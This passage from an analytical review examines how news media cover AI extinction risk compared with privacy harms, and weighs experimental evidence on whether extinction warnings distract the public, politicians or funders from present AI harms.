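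Concerns about surveillance or privacy appeared in 20% of the articles (about 42). The category closest to loss of control, "unforeseen risk, or run-away train", appeared in 9% (about 19). Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. By far the most common complaint, in 53% of the articles, was that AI had shortcomings or didn't work well enough.

The 20% isn't directly comparable to the 13.6% from the 27-country study. Vicsek and colleagues included articles that mentioned no harms from AI, and 18% of their sample mentioned only benefits. Their category also combined surveillance with privacy. Nearly half of the articles came from *The Wall Street Journal*, which mentioned most kinds of harm less often than the other two papers did.

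A bigger limitation is that the sample ended five months before ChatGPT came out, and before the leading builders' warnings of 2023. The study is good evidence that these three newspapers rarely wrote about extinction in the period it covers, but not about what they wrote afterwards.

### Studies that could not find extinction

Older studies of AI news are of limited help because most mapped its topics and tone, and few concentrated on harms. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the AAAI panel, studied coverage of AI in *The New York Times*. Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues studied five American newspapers from 2009 to 2018, and Leila Ouchchy and colleagues studied how the media presented the ethics of AI. Allaham and colleagues note that all three teams found a sharp rise in the amount of coverage.

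Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, counted risks by using software to search 3,098 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* for words connected with four dangers: surveillance, data bias, cyber-war and cyber-crime, and "information disorder" (false or misleading information).

Extinction was not on the list, so it could not appear in the results. If *The Guardian* had published an article saying that AI would kill everyone, the software would have recorded no risk in it unless the article also mentioned something like hacking. The list made sense for Nguyen and Hekman's purposes, since they were studying the risks of collecting and processing data, but their counts can't show that the press neglected extinction.

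*How news media frame data risks in their coverage of big data* (Nguyen, 2023) searched for the same four dangers in 5,423 articles about AI or big data that the same four outlets published between 2010 and 2021. Surveillance or privacy invasion came up in 20% of the articles on AI and about 30% of those on big data.

Nguyen's four categories are only weak evidence that the articles rarely mentioned other risks, such as extinction. He says the categories emerged from reading articles by hand, but he was looking specifically for data risks and ended up with the same four as the earlier study.

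### Mentions or main subjects?

Nguyen's study also shows how much the result depends on what counts as coverage. Besides searching for words, he used software to sort the articles into twelve topics according to which words tend to appear together. One topic, "AI Tech & Privacy", contained 8.6% of the articles, so privacy or surveillance was the main topic less than half as often as it was mentioned. Nguyen adds that many articles mentioned privacy without explaining how losing it would affect anybody.

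A difference like this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a researcher collects 100 articles about AI and finds the following:

| | Privacy | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject of the article | 4 | 9 |
| Mentioned in passing | 26 | 3 |
| Mentioned at all | 30 | 12 |

The answer depends on what is counted. Privacy gets two and a half times as many mentions as extinction, but extinction is the main subject more than twice as often as privacy.

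The percentages also depend on which articles a researcher leaves out. If 40 of the 100 articles describe no harm and the researcher drops them, as Allaham and colleagues did, the share mentioning privacy rises from 30% to 50%, and the share mentioning extinction rises from 12% to 20%. The ranking stays the same, but both worries look more common. In the 27-country study, privacy and existential risk would fall to about 5% and 3% if the shares were based on all 42,853 downloaded articles.

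The example is invented, but the pattern is plausible. A reviewer of a smart speaker can add a sentence about what the company does with recordings, but a sentence about AI causing human extinction would seem out of place. When journalists mention extinction, it is more likely to be the main subject of the article, although since 2023 a brief mention has also been natural in a profile of an executive who has warned about it.

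The 27-country count measures mentions, so an article was included in the 7.2% if at least one of the harms it mentioned was existential. The average article mentioned about three harms of all kinds, and those that mentioned existential risk contained about 1.4 existential ones. This suggests that many of them also discussed other dangers, but the number of harms doesn't show how much space each one got, since a single warning about extinction can fill a whole article and three other harms can fit in a paragraph.

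We can be reasonably confident that AI news mentioned privacy more often than extinction between 2022 and 2024, but none of these studies compares how often each was the main subject of an article.

The studies also count only news about AI or big data. Almost every article about AI causing extinction will contain one of the search terms, but plenty of articles about privacy won't. A report about a hospital that loses its patients' records, for example, might not mention AI. In the news as a whole, privacy's lead is probably much larger than any of these figures.

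### Why would privacy get steadier coverage?

Researchers use the term "news values" for the qualities editors look for in a story. A story is easier to publish if it reports a recent event, if the event affects people readers can picture, and if reporters can check the facts.

Many such events have concerned privacy. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, revealed secret mass surveillance programmes. Later Christopher Wylie revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used data from Facebook users. Nguyen and Hekman point out that both men relied on conventional news media to reach a broad public. The Cambridge Analytica scandal made news again when Congress called Mark Zuckerberg to explain Facebook's data practices.

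Laws and court cases can keep a subject in the news between scandals, because hearings, votes and fines are dated events that reporters can cover. Allaham and colleagues suspect that debates about regulation partly explain why rights-related risks came second in their 27-country ranking. Newspapers also have technology reporters who routinely cover data protection. These reporters can tell readers which settings to change or which password manager to use, but they have no similar advice for avoiding extinction.

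Identifiable victims are a weaker part of the explanation than they may seem, since a person whose data a company has sold may never find out. Nguyen found that even articles about privacy scandals were often vague about the harm to users. Discrimination has clearer victims. In one American case, facial recognition software matched a woman's face to a carjacking suspect's, and police wrongly arrested her when she was eight months pregnant.

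Journalists have even less to report about extinction, because it has no past victims and no date, and before 2023 few prominent AI builders were warning about it in public. Vicsek and colleagues found that 90% of the 208 articles they studied focused on the present. Only five were exclusively about the future, and most of the articles that were mainly about the future emphasized benefits.

Reporters' choice of sources probably mattered too, since people launching AI products say little about the risk that later systems might kill everyone. In the same sample, 155 articles quoted somebody from a company and only eight quoted an activist. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of those in which nobody quoted had a stake.

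The evidence that privacy coverage is steadier is limited. In the six-country study, privacy and security was the only category whose share did not differ significantly between countries, but that doesn't show that coverage was steady over time. Nguyen found that privacy was already a common concern in early coverage of big data, when articles didn't yet mention data bias or false information. But scandals should produce sudden peaks in privacy coverage, and Nguyen's counts of data risks began to fall in 2020. To settle the question, a researcher would have to count articles on privacy and articles on extinction month by month over several years.

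News values also explain why the balance could change. The Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation gave reporters a date, a victim and a named insider, much as the Snowden story had. The newest articles in these five studies date from October 2024, so the studies can't show whether coverage of extinction overtook coverage of privacy in September 2026.

### Do sensational stories about extinction dominate?

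Sara Hooker's complaint about public discussion of AI and Roman Yampolskiy's about sensational news both suggest that they do.

In the 27-country study, about 93% of the articles that reported a harm did not mention existential risk, even though the period included the warnings of 2023. Allaham and colleagues conclude that the news media focused more on harms already happening than on what public figures say about superintelligence. In the three American newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied, the words "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" rarely appeared, and writers who used them were usually criticizing hype.

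Similar shares of researchers in the University College London survey named privacy (4.0%) and existential risk (3.4%) as worries. If anything, privacy had a bigger lead over extinction in the news than among researchers.

Still, the 7.2% amounts to about 1,180 articles in 34 months, or slightly more than one a day, and that counts only the quarter of the selected articles that Allaham and colleagues could download. Someone who follows AI closely could have read one article a day that mentioned extinction and two that mentioned privacy, but might not have remembered a brief mention of privacy, such as a sentence about data in a phone review.

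An average over 34 months can also hide a short period in which extinction got more coverage than privacy. Suppose half of the 1,180 articles mentioning extinction appeared in the three months around the May 2023 statement, while articles mentioning privacy appeared at an even rate. In those months, about 197 articles a month would have mentioned extinction and about 65 would have mentioned privacy. Someone who formed an opinion of AI news that spring would have correctly noticed more coverage of extinction, even though privacy got more over the full 34 months.

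These counts also give every article the same weight, so a front-page interview with Geoffrey Hinton counts as much as a short item that almost nobody opened. If stories about extinction get bigger headlines and more readers, they could take up much more of the public's attention than 7.2%. To find out, researchers would need to know how many people read each article, which none of the five studies measured.

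## Does coverage of extinction risk distract people from present harms?

Reading a few headlines about AI ending humanity doesn't seem to make people less concerned about biased algorithms, misinformation or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found this in experiments on 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. This is good evidence against one form of the claim that extinction warnings are a distraction. But many critics who make the claim mean that the warnings distract governments and research funders, which the experiments didn't study.

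People have limited attention, so some critics argue that coverage of extinction risk distracts them from present harms. In a 2023 editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature* told its readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and regretted it, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that vague talk of extinction is a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Katja Grace replied that the different concerns together are a reason for care.

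Critics often say that distracting people from present harms suits technology companies. Yet Swoboda and colleagues count Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, among those who wanted current problems to get people's full attention, so calling extinction risk a distraction can suit a company too. The concern about distraction also predates the headlines of 2023. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, experts worried that stories about superintelligence might draw attention from pressing issues.

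Because attention is limited, coverage of extinction risk could distract the public, politicians or foundations from present harms. People who read about extinction might worry less about their privacy. Politicians might draft laws about superintelligence instead of discrimination or working conditions. Foundations might fund alignment research instead of studies of biased hiring software. Any of these could happen without the others, since a voter can stay just as worried about facial recognition while her senator spends the year on superintelligence.

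### What did Hoes and Gilardi find?

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether coverage of extinction risk distracts the public from present harms. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

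One group read five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, or how significant their impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. A dash means the study didn't use that rating.

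| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

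Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they corrected for the number of tests because 69 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false alarms on average even if the headlines had no effect. Only the +0.28, +0.25 and +0.18 effects remained statistically significant. The headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of ending humanity. In Study 1 they also made people think it more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the headlines distracted people from present harms.

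The −0.42 is the only result that critics could use. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). It is about 5% of the scale's range, not much less than the 6% or 7% by which the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe. Someone who had seen only Study 2 might reasonably have concluded that extinction headlines make present harms look less important.

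Study 3 was larger, and its participants rated every statement instead of one from each category. It found a slight rise in the same rating. The published p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the result is hard to reconcile with a drop of more than about 0.2. Half of Study 2's participants were British and none of Study 3's were, so there could still be an effect only in Britain. Hoes and Gilardi are therefore more careful in their text than in their title, writing that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

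In every group of Study 3, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. They rated the two as having about equal impact, which is hard to understand if they were picturing human extinction.

### What can five headlines not show?

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more cautious, saying in a University of Zurich statement only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reads the result as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open the effect on funding and regulation.

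Even for individuals, rating a harm is different from paying attention to it. After reading about extinction, a person might still consider biased hiring software as likely and as harmful as before, but talk about it less.

The experiments also gave people extra reading, whereas a newspaper has limited space. If an editor drops an article about facial recognition to make room for an interview about extinction, readers lose whatever they would have learned from the dropped article. Comparing the extinction group with people who read nothing can't detect that loss, so it would be better to compare it with the group that read about immediate harms.

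The experiments also didn't test long exposure, such as reading about extinction every week for a year. The best clue to its effects comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, which works on public awareness of the risk. Since December 2022 it has asked samples of 300 Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. The share who named AI without prompting rose from 7% in the first survey to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026.

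The last ten-point rise is slightly more than chance would easily produce in samples this small. The participants came from Prolific and may know more about AI than most people. YouGov's figure in August 2025 was only 16%, even though its respondents could pick AI from a list. Still, the rise since 2022 is too large to dismiss. It may come from news coverage, use of the technology or both. The survey doesn't show whether worry about privacy fell over the same period. People who now write "AI" may have stopped writing "asteroids".

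Many voters in the November 2026 midterms cared about data centers, which people mostly opposed for local reasons. The midterms came after the September warnings, so if extinction had displaced all other concerns by then, we might expect voters to have focused on it instead.

### Have politicians and funders been distracted?

Swoboda and colleagues examine the political form of the claim, that talk of extinction produces hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, and makes companies' public statements and politicians' bills focus on the future. They find little evidence for any of this. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and executives influenced policy long before anyone asked them about extinction.

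Swoboda and colleagues draw their best examples from law. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues concede that the British government's AI Safety Summit emphasized existential risk, but they think this was natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits discuss global warming more than habitat loss.

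These examples show that politicians didn't forget about present harms, but not what they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Working on the vetoed bill presumably left California's legislators less time for other work. One of the paper's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. A critic would probably have picked different examples, though the co-author's affiliation doesn't make these wrong.

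There is less evidence on whether attention to extinction risk draws research money away from present harms, and it neither confirms nor refutes the claim. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that organizations working on AI ethics were still receiving funding in 2023, but it doesn't cover later years. Continued funding also doesn't rule out distraction. For example, a foundation that had planned to double its grants for research on bias might have raised them by only a fifth because the rest of its new money went to alignment.

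### How far can one evening move people?

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments and common questions to him for 35 minutes, and the audience also asked questions.

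Kestin and Soares describe the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of about 180 people who attended, 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

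People who knew less about the arguments moved more. (The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about them.)

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

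The fall among experts comes from two people and may mean nothing. The rest of the pattern is plausible because people who have heard an argument many times learn little from hearing it again.

Self-selection explains much of the high starting point. Before Soares spoke, 93% of these people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed with the same statement.

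Self-selection can't produce the six-point rise in the same way, since the study compares each person with themselves. But it does make the rise a poor guide to how the talk would affect other people. Those who chose to hear Soares may be unusually open to his case, which would make the rise larger than it would be for others. On the other hand, anyone who arrived at 95% had little room to move up. Another forty people answered only the first survey, and if none of them changed their minds, the average rise falls to between four and five points.

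Some people may also have felt expected to give a higher answer after such a talk, though the survey was anonymous. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and the speaker co-wrote it. The survey also had no questions about privacy or jobs, so it can't show whether the talk distracted people from present harms.

### Does it matter how the article is written?

Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes a randomized experiment on 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Three groups read an article explaining how AI could lead to catastrophe. One version was frightening, another was hopeful about efforts to reduce the risk, and the third moved from fear to hope. In the control group, 2% gave existential risk from AI the highest of seven ratings, compared with 9% of those who read the frightening version. If the four groups were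 equal in size, those shares represent about six and 27 people.

All three articles raised support for regulating AI. The frightening one raised support for a six-month pause the most, but readers also found it less credible. Johanna asks for caution because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone could have caused the differences.

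Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction is a bad subject for campaigns because people avoid reminders of death. But Johanna's frightened readers reported slightly stronger intentions than the control group to read and talk about the risks.

But Trippenbach and colleagues do have evidence that people find other messages more compelling. In October 2025 they had 1,063 Americans compare 18 short messages, four at a time, and pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst overall. The study didn't test whether any of the messages changed people's opinions. If this result is right, campaigners who talk about extinction are competing with more compelling subjects, so extinction is less likely to push those subjects aside easily. A smaller piece of evidence suggests that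 the subjects needn't compete. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports focus groups in which a story that began with jobs, children and privacy and ended with catastrophe appealed to both liberals and conservatives.

An older experiment comes close to testing the reverse question of whether coverage of present harms distracts people from extinction risk. Obozintsev (2018), in *From Skynet to Siri*, gave 176 students different versions of an article about software that recognizes emotions. Some versions warned about privacy. The warnings did not detectably raise or lower the students' worry that AI could threaten the human race. With about 44 students per version, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

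### How long does it last?

None of these experiments questioned people again weeks later. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* cites a review that found the effects of news framing outlast the first reading, but that could mean days or months. About half of the AI researchers Vael Gates interviewed reported a lasting effect months later, but they had spent far longer on the subject than someone reading headlines, and they were judging the effect from memory.

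The best measurement of how persuasion fades comes from research on other subjects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with 2,782 people 5 to 10 months after an AI system or a human had tried to change their attitudes in conversation. About 14% of the AI system's effect remained, while the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

If the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines faded at the same rate, the quarter of a point they added on a five-point scale would shrink to about 0.04 points by the following spring, too little for anyone to notice. But outside an experiment, people see new headlines before the effect of earlier ones has worn off. An experiment that sent one group news about extinction every week for several months, and another group news about present harms, could show whether the effects accumulate and whether worry about present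 harms then declines.
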